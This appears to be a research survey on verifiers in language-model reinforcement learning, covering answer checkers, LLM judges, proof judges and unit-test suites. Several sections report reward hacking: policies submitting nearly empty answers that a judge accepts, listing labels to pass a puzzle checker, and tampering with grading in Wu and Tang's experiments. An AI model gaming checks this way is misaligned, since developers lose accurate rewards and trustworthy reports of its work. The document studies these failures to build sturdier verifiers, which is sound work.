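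On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the policy trained on this combination solved 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. The policy trained on SWE-RM alone improved quickly at first but leveled off lower than with the combination. Training on a poorly calibrated reward model with similar selection performance gave much worse results. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the policy trained on the poorly calibrated model solved 15.0%, compared with 30.0% for tests alone and 32.5% for the combination.

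Neither hybrid removes the hard check's false positives. However low its learned score, a wrong output that the check accepts still earns at least as much as any output the check rejects. The reward model can make failures more informative, but keeping wrong answers from the top of the ranking still depends on the check.

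## Answer checkers and trained judges in mathematics

In mathematics, the hard check in a hybrid reward is usually a program that compares the policy's final answer with an answer key. This is difficult because equivalent answers can be written in different forms. If the key gives an angle as π/4 and the policy writes 45°, the program needs a rule to match them. Developers can keep adding rules or ask a language model whether the two answers are equivalent.

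A judge with an answer key has an easier task than the judges discussed earlier, which had to work out the answer themselves. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *VerifyBench* that Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a judge fell from 95.8% to 78.9% without the key.

### Rules that reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested both kinds of checker on fixed data and then trained policies against them. The fixed data were 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics training datasets. GPT-4o labeled whether each answer matched the answer key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

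A widely used rule-based checker from Hugging Face had a precision of about 99% or more on every collection of questions when grading answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model. Its recall (true positive rate) was about 95% on the older MATH problems, 88% on the more challenging Skywork-OR1 collection, and only 47% on general science questions, where answers vary more in form.

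Rule-based checkers also had lower recall for strong solvers than for weak ones. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve complicated problems whose correct answers the rules reject. The false negative rate of a rule-based checker therefore rises on harder material, because of the form of the answer rather than the depth of the reasoning.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of the roughly 250,000 problems in the Big-Math collection four times. Of the 226,000 answers that another rule-based checker rejected, 38.5% were correct. If the checker accepted nearly all of the other 770,000 or so answers, its false negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejected) was about 10%, in line with Huang and colleagues' results. The checker most often rejected correct answers because of words in the answer, formatting or notation.

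A 10% false negative rate does harm mainly because the errors cluster on problems with awkward answers. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Early in training, all eight rollouts were wrong on 50% of the problems according to the rules, but on only 35% according to language-model labels. So about three in ten of the groups that the rules rejected entirely contained a correct answer, and the policy learned nothing from them. The gap narrowed later in training. The team had picked problems on which few answers passed the rules, which favors problems with awkward answers.

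### Sending the rejected answers to a judge

Because the rules almost never accept a wrong answer, Huang and colleagues kept them as a first stage and sent only the rejected answers to a small language model. The combination accepts every answer the rules accept, plus any that the model accepts, so its true positive and false positive rates can't be lower than those of the rules alone.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mostly competition problems. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems to measure the true reward. The table shows each checker's results on fixed answers to DeepScaleR problems, followed by the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks. That average was 41.0 before training.

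| Checker | Precision | Recall | Best score after training | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | None seen |
| Rules, then a general-purpose model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | None seen |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned as a judge | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | From about step 450 |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 | None seen |

The general-purpose model has 1.5 billion parameters and no special training in checking answers. Adding it raised the final score by 2.3 points and lengthened training by about 26%. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. This raised its average recall across the four collections, on answers the rules had rejected, from 49% to 62%, and its average precision from 68% to 73%.

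Training against the fine-tuned judge went well at first. Around step 450, the judge's reward rose sharply and diverged from the true reward, which later fell steeply. The policy's benchmark accuracy also collapsed. The policy had learned to submit nearly empty or meaningless answers, which the judge accepted.

The same thing happened on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the curves diverged at about step 400, and the policy scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for training with rules alone. On general science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps. That policy fell from 36.4% to 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while training with rules alone raised the score to 41.4%. The exploit appeared soonest where the rules missed the most correct answers, but three runs on different data are not enough to establish why.

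Youden's index (J) would again not have revealed a judge's tendency to accept nearly empty answers, because a test set of honest attempts contains none. Assuming half of the DeepScaleR answers in the fixed test were correct, J was about 0.95 for the combination with the general-purpose model and about 0.96 for the one with the fine-tuned judge.

### Why hard problems reward an empty answer

Huang and colleagues afterwards tested the judges on deliberately misleading answers to 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of the nearly empty answers, and the general-purpose model it came from accepted 23.6%. Larger models usually did better, but not always. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%, while its mathematics version accepted 18.9%.

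This matters most on hard tasks, where the group average that an output has to beat is low. The following comparison is not in the paper. On a problem with a pass rate of 50%, honest attempts earn an average reward of about 0.5, while an empty answer that the judge accepts 29.5% of the time earns about 0.3. On a problem with a pass rate of 1%, honest attempts earn about 0.026, including rewards for wrong answers that the judge accepts by mistake, so the empty answer earns about 11 times as much. A policy can learn to give empty answers on problems it cannot solve, and may then also give them on problems it can.

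By the same calculation, the general-purpose model should also have been exploitable. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to find the weakness. The run may also have ended before a rare behavior became common. One run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

The xVerify judges, which give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, resisted these attacks best. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted 0.2% of the nearly empty answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with this judge as the second stage, the measured and true rewards never differed by more than 0.004. They suggest that a misleading answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, and that training on plain verdicts teaches a judge to ignore surface features. Size does not explain the difference, because the half-billion-parameter xVerify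 was just as resistant. But the xVerify judges were also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving out the reasoning.

### Large gains in accuracy, small gains in training

On the DeepScaleR answers that the rules had rejected, general-verifier, a judge trained for this task, had a recall of 80% and a precision of 90%, compared with 50% and 70% for the general-purpose model. Yet the policy trained with general-verifier scored 57.0, and the one trained with the general-purpose model scored 57.3. The xVerify run can be compared with the others on only one benchmark, the 30-problem AIME 2024 competition, where it scored 21.7%, against 20.4% with the general-purpose model and 15.3% with rules alone.

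The rules already accept 93.5% of the correct answers to DeepScaleR problems, so even a much better judge can recover at most the other 6.5%. Replacing the general-purpose model with general-verifier raises the whole checker's recall by only 2 points.

Xu and colleagues tested their judge, TinyV, under more favorable conditions, on 5,000 training problems chosen because the rules had rejected correct answers to them. TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 159,000 labeled examples. Like the judges above, it checks only answers that the rules reject, and it adds about 6% to the cost of training.

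| Policy | Checker in training | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules, then TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules, then TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

HardVerify-Math is the team's own set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second, and most of the second policy's gain came from four AMC problems.

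The scoring may hide part of the benefit of training with TinyV. Xu and colleagues used a language model to grade HardVerify-Math but a rule-based checker to grade the other benchmarks. Training on rules alone rewards a policy only for answers in a form the rules accept. A policy trained with TinyV is under less pressure to use that form, so the rule-based checker may mark more of its correct answers wrong. TinyV did speed up learning, as the theory of random false negatives predicts.

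### Answers that are complicated objects

The choice of verifier matters far more when the answer is a matrix, a set of conditions or a piecewise function, because these can be written in many equivalent ways. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or short expressions, and on their own collection of graduate-level problems with complicated answers. The table gives average scores across mathematics and science benchmarks. The model scored 13.3 before this training.

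| Verifier | Trained on simple answers | Trained on complicated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (math-verify) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general-purpose model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

With simple answers, the best and worst verifiers were less than 2 points apart. With complicated answers, training against the rules improved the policy little, training against the small judge made it worse than before, and training against the large judge produced the best policy.

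Aggarwal and colleagues had people label 168 answers on which the rules disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model. The rules were right on only 6% of them, general-verifier on 82.7% and GPT-OSS-120B on 95.2%. The rules' overall accuracy is much higher than 6%, because this sample contains only disputed answers. Aggarwal and colleagues infer that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage.

The size of the decline suggests that the policy trained with general-verifier learned to trigger false positives. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, as if it had stopped solving problems rather than learned slowly. The rules made more errors on the disputed answers, but the policy trained with them still improved a little. In the earlier experiments with deliberately added errors, false positives that the policy could trigger caused this kind of collapse, and Huang and colleagues found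 that general-verifier accepted 22–29% of some kinds of misleading answer.

The same judge worked well in Huang and colleagues' training runs, where it checked only the answers that the rules had rejected and most of the answer keys were short. Here it was the only verifier, and the keys were complicated. A developer therefore cannot assume that a judge's accuracy on one set of problems will carry over to another.

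### How accurate does a judge need to be?

VerifyBench, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues, has 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, half correct and half wrong, each paired with a reference answer. At least two people labeled each answer. The hard version has 1,000 answers on which five strong judges split three to two.

| Judge | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.9% | 87.9% |
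| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Rules (math-verify) | 67.0% | 76.0% |

Several of these falls are partly a result of how the hard version was selected. Two or three of the five judges must be wrong on every disputed answer, so those five, which include Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, could average at most about 60% on the hard version. The falls of 8 points for GPT-OSS-120B and more than 20 for GPT-4o are more informative because neither model is one of the five. Since 71% of the answers in the hard version are wrong, a program that rejected everything would score 71%. This is probably why the rules, which reject too many answers, appear to improve. Yan and colleagues observed that when larger models misjudge disputed answers, they tend to accept wrong ones, which is the more damaging error on tasks with a low pass rate.

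Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on a large mathematics collection, using judges of different quality, to see how these scores relate to training gains. Judges with 92% and 95% accuracy on the standard version led to clear gains. Those with 61% and 81% accuracy helped less, and training against a weak judge could even make the policy worse.

Half of the answers in the standard version are correct, so the four judges' accuracies correspond to a J of about 0.22, 0.62, 0.84 and 0.90. If the judges' errors were random, training should help at any of these values. If a weak judge does harm, either the policy has learned to exploit it or the judge's J is much lower on the policy's answers than on the benchmark. The dividing line somewhere below 92% is therefore a rule of thumb for these models and problems, and a far more accurate checker still failed in Huang and colleagues' runs.

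*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with the same name, compared judges on about 4,000 university-level science and mathematics questions. Judges trained for checking were the most accurate, but they rejected more correct answers than general-purpose models, which risked accepting more wrong ones. When judges had to reply in a few words, the best one was right on 96.5% of chemistry answers and 89.1% of answers overall. Since the four subjects had about the same number of questions each, this implies roughly 79% in mathematics, the lowest of the four.

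### Proofs, where there is no answer to match

An answer key can't be used to check a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a judge to check proofs written in ordinary language, then trained a policy against it. The paper reports that models trained on final answers often declared proofs valid despite obvious flaws.

They began with 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The judge reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score. In training, its reward was

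1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

provided that it followed the required format.

This reward does not depend on the faults the judge lists, so a judge could earn full reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0 while inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the judge's written criticisms, and trained a second judge to do the same. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's grade, so that a correct score with invented faults no longer earned full reward. The average grade for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. The 0.96 is weak evidence that the criticisms improved, though, because it comes from the second judge, whose grade was part of the training reward. Gao and colleagues found that a score used as a training reward can keep rising after true quality has started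 to fall.

The policy must write a proof and then assess it by the same standards. Its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (grade for its self-assessment)

A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0 if the policy rates it perfect, but can earn 0.24 if the policy correctly explains why it fails. On a hard problem, where every proof in a group may be worthless, these differences still produce a gradient. That gradient can train the policy to recognize its own failed proofs, but it can't show the policy how to prove the theorem.

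### Keeping the judge ahead of the policy

As the policy improves, its errors become subtler and the judge misses more of them, which is the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found across solvers of different strength. Retraining the judge on the new proofs requires new labels, and these take experts longer to produce as the problems get harder. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with extra checking. For each proof:

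1. The judge writes many independent analyses.
2. The second judge reviews every analysis that reports a fault, several times over, and the analysis counts only if most of the reviews confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported fault survives review, the label is 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

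If the analyses are independent and each has a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. Repetition also produces more false alarms. If each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, 96% of flawless proofs will receive at least one such report, so the procedure depends on the second judge to reject these. The procedure works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

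In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but don't report the rate of agreement.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from mathematicians' grades of the finished model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Every proof of a fully solved problem passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Heavy checking therefore separated good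 proofs from bad ones very well on these 24 problems.

Other results in the paper were graded less independently. The model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, but DeepSeek's own judge did the grading.

The contest results show that training against such a judge can produce a very strong prover, but not how much updating the judge contributed, since Shao and colleagues report neither a run with a fixed judge nor the judge's error rates from round to round. The calculation above also leaves out the possibility that the judge cannot detect a certain kind of flaw at all, in which case running 64 analyses instead of one won't help. This risk is greater here because each round's policy starts from the judge's parameters, so the two may miss the same kinds of flaws.

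Aggarwal and colleagues provide some separate evidence for training a judge on the current policy's outputs. Their judge compares several answers to the same question and scores them relative to each other. Policies trained with it did better than those trained with either a judge that had learned from other models' outputs or the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which had no special training as a judge.

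## Unit tests for short programs

Developers can check a program by running it, which they can't do with a proof in ordinary language. A unit test pairs one input with the output that a correct program should give. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) states the standard reward for a program C and a suite of m tests:

R(C) = 1 if C gives the expected output on all m inputs, and 0 otherwise

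A useful test suite must be sound, meaning that it passes correct programs, and discriminative, meaning that it fails plausible but wrong ones. These properties keep its true positive rate high and its false positive rate low.

Passing a suite of m tests is direct evidence only about those m inputs. A contest problem may allow lists of 100,000 numbers of up to a billion each, so even a large suite covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

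If a suite's m tests were drawn at random, a program that fails on a share f of all inputs would pass all of them with probability (1 − f)^m. With 100 tests, a program that fails on 1% of inputs would pass 37% of the time, and one that fails on a millionth of them would pass 99.99% of the time. More random tests would barely help in the second case, so the suite needs an input chosen to expose the mistake.

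*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) compared how well different test suites caught buggy programs, using submissions that the contest site AtCoder had rejected. Suites of at most 50 inputs designed by coding agents caught about 92–93% of these programs. Random suites of the same size caught about 83%, and AtCoder's own tests caught 93.6%.

### A program that fails only on unusual inputs

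*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example problem from AtCoder. Up to 100,000 squares stand in a row, each with a height. A player starts on any square and moves right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the largest possible number of moves. For heights 5, 9, 6, 2, 7, the answer is 2, from 9 to 6 to 2.

Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote a program that tries every starting square and walks right until it meets a higher one. Its answers are correct, but it can be far too slow.

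On random heights, almost every walk ends within a few comparisons. The chance that k heights in a row are in descending order is 1/k!, so a walk takes an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + …, or about 1.7 comparisons, and the whole list takes about 172,000. If the heights descend along the whole row, every walk continues to the last square, and the program needs about 5 billion comparisons and exceeds the time limit. A good solution reads the list once, counting moves and resetting the count at each rise, and needs about 100,000 comparisons on any input.

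Neither small tests nor large random ones can distinguish the two programs. The chance that 100,000 random heights contain a descending run of even 20 squares is about 4 in 100 trillion, and a run of 20 would hardly slow the program down.

Tests for harder algorithmic problems depend more on worst-case inputs. The obvious method is often fast enough for an easy problem, but on a hard one it may give correct answers too slowly, and the task is to find a faster method. A suite needs both worst-case inputs and a time limit to reject these slow solutions. Among the incorrect programs that He and colleagues collected from three language models, 30.0% failed by running out of time, compared with 14.9% of incorrect human submissions.

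Test coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, does not detect this weakness. One ordinary pair of numbers can run every line of the standard method for finding a greatest common divisor, but it takes a special pair, such as two consecutive Fibonacci numbers, to make the method do the most work. He and colleagues found that 36 of 163 programs written by GPT-4o were too slow, and none of the 36 timed out on tests generated to maximize coverage.

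### Wrong programs that pass

He et al. report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, an older collection of programming problems, are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass in CodeContests are too slow. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, gives the same percentages, but its 46% includes programs that are either wrong or too slow, and only 4% gave wrong answers. On APPS, 70% were wrong or too slow.

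The AlphaCode team made these estimates by manually checking one accepted program for each of 50 problems. The 60% figure therefore represents 30 programs and has a margin of error of about 14 points. The paper calls it a false positive rate, but it is the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, or one minus reward precision. The model made up to 10,000 attempts per APPS problem and up to a million per CodeContests problem, which gave rare wrong programs many chances to pass the tests.

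Researchers have known about weak tests for years. In 2023, the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval, a popular set of short Python exercises, about 80 times as many tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19–29% with the added tests, depending on the number of attempts allowed.

### Generating harder tests

HardTestGen, the method in He and colleagues' paper, asks a language model to write programs that generate inputs, because models make mistakes when they write out large inputs directly. It combines four kinds of test:

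- small inputs that the model writes itself, imitating the examples in the problem
- random inputs within the allowed ranges
- inputs for each possible kind of answer, so that a yes-or-no problem doesn't get only "yes" cases
- inputs designed to defeat particular bad solutions, which the model first has to describe

For the problem with the squares, the last kind of input included a strictly descending list. A separate program removes inputs that break the problem's rules. The method then runs up to eight human-written solutions on the remaining inputs and keeps the tests on which solutions agree. The team used GPT-4o to build tests for 26,600 problems, at about $0.23 per problem.

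The table shows reward precision on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The difficulty levels come from the Chinese programming site Luogu and describe how hard a problem is for people, not the model's pass rate.

| Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 92.6% | 63.9% | 39.3% | 10.8% |
| TACO | 96.4% | 76.0% | 53.8% | 17.8% |
| HardTestGen, small inputs only | 88.3% | 44.4% | 29.0% | 8.0% |
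| HardTestGen, without the targeted inputs | 95.0% | 53.2% | 62.8% | 47.7% |
| HardTestGen, all tests | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |

For every suite, precision is much lower on the hardest group of problems than on the easiest, partly because the model writes fewer correct programs for hard problems. On the hardest group, the same TACO tests had a precision of 17.8% for this model, 34.1% for its 14-billion-parameter version and 63.3% for GPT-4o. He et al. don't report false positive rates by difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from the tests themselves.

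Comparing two suites on the same programs avoids this problem because the pass rate is the same for both. Precision and the true positive rates together show that on the hardest group, TACO's tests accepted about 5.5 times as many wrong programs as HardTestGen's. On the easiest group, HardTestGen's tests accepted slightly more wrong programs than TACO's, so the careful choice of inputs helped only on harder problems.

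The figures for the hardest group seem to be based on only about 20 correct programs. The reported percentages fit HardTestGen accepting 34 programs, 19 of them correct, and TACO accepting about 101, 18 of them correct. The labels are also imperfect, because He and colleagues treated AtCoder's official tests as the truth, and Xie and colleagues found bugs in 906 (about 4.4%) of 20,375 human submissions that those tests had accepted.

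### What stricter tests cost

Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. On one contest problem, HardTestGen's large inputs caught all three slow programs but also made the only correct one time out. In a larger example from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), new tests for one training problem cut the false positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct programs accepted fell from 100% to 80.52%. The paper treats this trade-off as acceptable.

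The formulas from earlier sections support that judgment on hard tasks. The last two columns give J / σ, the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts, assuming random errors.

| Tests | J | Reward precision at a 1% pass rate | Advantage gap at 1% | Advantage gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 4.7% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Stricter | 0.78 | 21.3% | 4.1 | 1.6 |

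The stricter suite has a slightly lower J, but it doubles the advantage gap when correct programs are rare and makes almost no difference when half the programs are correct. On another problem in the same paper, however, the new tests ran so slowly that most correct programs failed.

### Training on better tests

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. They then evaluated both trained models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench.

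| Policy | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained on TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained on HardTestGen's tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Better tests helped, but the gain on the first attempt was only about 1 point over the untrained model. The gain within ten attempts was larger, at nine more problems solved. Each result comes from a single run of at most 100 steps.

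Another experiment in the paper suggests that differences of a point or so are unreliable. The team fine-tuned the same model separately on 5,000 of its own solutions that passed the tests, 5,000 that failed and a random mixture of 5,000. First-attempt accuracy fell in every case, to 36.0%, 34.0% and 32.8% respectively. The mixture did worse than the failed solutions alone, which is hard to explain except as noise or an accident of this setup.

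*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) also reports that training works better with tests that produce fewer false positives. It finds that many tests in CodeContests+, an expanded version of CodeContests, are very similar to one another, which limits their value for training.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang's experiment gives the best evidence on what naturally weak tests do to a policy. Zhang fixed the analysis plan in advance and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used only the extra tests from EvalPlus, about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang scored all the policies with the extra tests on 292 held-out problems.

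The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out problems, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. About 15% of their rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and this share did not grow during training.

The result puts a useful bound on the damage, but training raised held-out accuracy by only about 2 points on average, so a loss of 0.74 points would be more than a third of the gain. The models were also small and the runs short. Zhang later trained two other model families for 800 steps and again found no growth in the wrongly rewarded share, although for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of 4 points.

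Failing the extra tests doesn't prove a program is wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them in the original experiment and confirmed bugs in 47.6%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, inputs that broke the problem's rules, or time limits. In the two other model families, the confirmed shares were 45.4% and 62.8%.

The errors were concentrated on a few problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each of the 250 problems. On 77 problems, some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those 77 problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. This check needs little compute and predicted where the errors would occur far better than problem difficulty did,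 though partly because it measures the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, which already reflects the pass rate.

Many programs with real bugs earned reward without lowering average accuracy, partly because correct programs passed the original tests too. When a group contained both kinds, they had the same reward and the same advantage, so GRPO did not favor the buggy programs over the correct ones. All accepted programs failed the extra tests in only about 12% of the groups that had at least one accepted program.

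The policy could also learn little from these bugs that would carry over to other problems. Zhang found the same wrong outputs in samples from the untrained models, and no sign of a deliberate exploit. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A misreading of one exercise is unlikely to earn reward on the next, whereas the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, or an empty answer given to a judge that wrongly accepts it, could earn reward on any problem.

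The policy seldom wrote correct programs to begin with on the problems whose tests most often accepted incorrect ones, so those weak tests did more to prevent learning than to destroy an existing skill. They could do more harm to a stronger policy that might have learned from those problems.

### A shortcut that works on every problem

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a checker with a more general weakness. In their logic puzzles, a model gets descriptions of several trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and must find the rule behind the labels, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". The checker confirms only that the answer gives every train the right label. A model can therefore earn full reward by listing the eastbound trains without finding any rule.

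To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and rechecked the same answer. Unlike a list of names, a real rule still works after the renaming.

Together, the models used about 40 such shortcuts on the easier half of the puzzles and about 460 on the harder half. Most came from GPT-5 Nano, which used a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and solved only 3% of them. The larger GPT-5 solved half of those 250 puzzles and used a shortcut once.

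Difficulty alone did not make models use shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B solved 2% of the hardest puzzles but never used a shortcut, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more training of the same kind, used 13 in total. GPT-5 Mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

Helff and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model against each checker. With the original checker, the measured and true rewards separated around step 250. The measured reward kept rising while the true reward leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the checker that renamed the objects, there was almost no gap. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between models, because the two runs differed only in the verifier.

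The shortcut works however complicated the rule is, while honest attempts succeed less often as the rules get harder. The puzzles also include the labels that the checker will test. Zhang's policies could not see their unit tests, so they could not list the expected answers and had no equally simple shortcut.

### When honest reward is scarce

Comparing easy and hard puzzles cannot separate the difficulty of a problem from the lack of reward for solving it. Wu and Tang (2026) varied the reward directly in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems in an environment designed to let the models interfere with the grading, though the prompts never suggested it.

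Both policies tried to interfere from the start but mostly failed. After about 10 steps they switched to trying to solve the problems, but few of their solutions were correct. From about step 25 they interfered again, this time successfully, and interference soon dominated training. The pattern appeared in all five repetitions for each model.

With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to interfering with the grading, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did. In another experiment, Wu and Tang capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, with caps from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. Both models returned to interfering sooner when the cap was lower. The problems and the weakness in the grading stayed the same, so the shortage of reward for honest solutions was itself a cause. This fits the earlier calculation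 for nearly empty answers, in which a low pass rate made it more rewarding to exploit an existing weakness.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini interfered with the grading in 99.9% of test attempts and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. When the grading was secure, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B solved 1.9%. The same models trained without the opportunity to interfere solved 15.2% and 6.8%. Wu and Tang acknowledge that protecting the tests is simpler than the countermeasures they studied. That protection would not have helped with the logic puzzles, where the policies exploited the checker without tampering with it.

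## Test suites for changes to real software

Tests for changes to existing software can miss mistakes, as tests for short programs do, but they can also require things that nobody asked for. This is because a request to change a program, unlike a programming contest problem, rarely states exactly which output is correct for each input.

### From an old bug report to a training task

Most tasks of this kind follow the format of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts with an issue, a post that describes a bug or a missing feature. A developer resolved that issue with a pull request, a set of proposed changes containing a fix and some tests. The policy receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. The developer's fix becomes the reference fix, and the tests stay hidden from the policy.

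OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests used to grade a patch, which is the set of changes the policy makes to the code. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups.

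Builders usually accept a task once the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix. As *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out, this evaluates the tests on only two patches, the empty patch and the reference fix. It can't show how the tests will classify the thousands of other patches a policy will write.

Developers write these tests to confirm their own fix, often after a discussion that the policy can't see. In one task from the Python library scikit-learn, the issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning with the particular wording that developers settled on while discussing the pull request. In another task, the tests import a helper function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a valid fix without that function fails immediately. A third task comes from a pull request that resolved three issues, and the tests cover all three,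 but the policy gets the text of only one.

Tests can also check too little. The *SWE-ABS* slides (2026) describe a task from the web framework Django in which a correct patch must convert a password to text. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

### OpenAI's audits

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. In 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer found a serious risk that the tests would reject valid solutions, and in 38.3%, at least one found the description seriously vague. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and released 500 of the others as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's success rate was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Its success rate also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully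 explain the increase.

Many flawed tasks passed the screening. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a valid solution could omit. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

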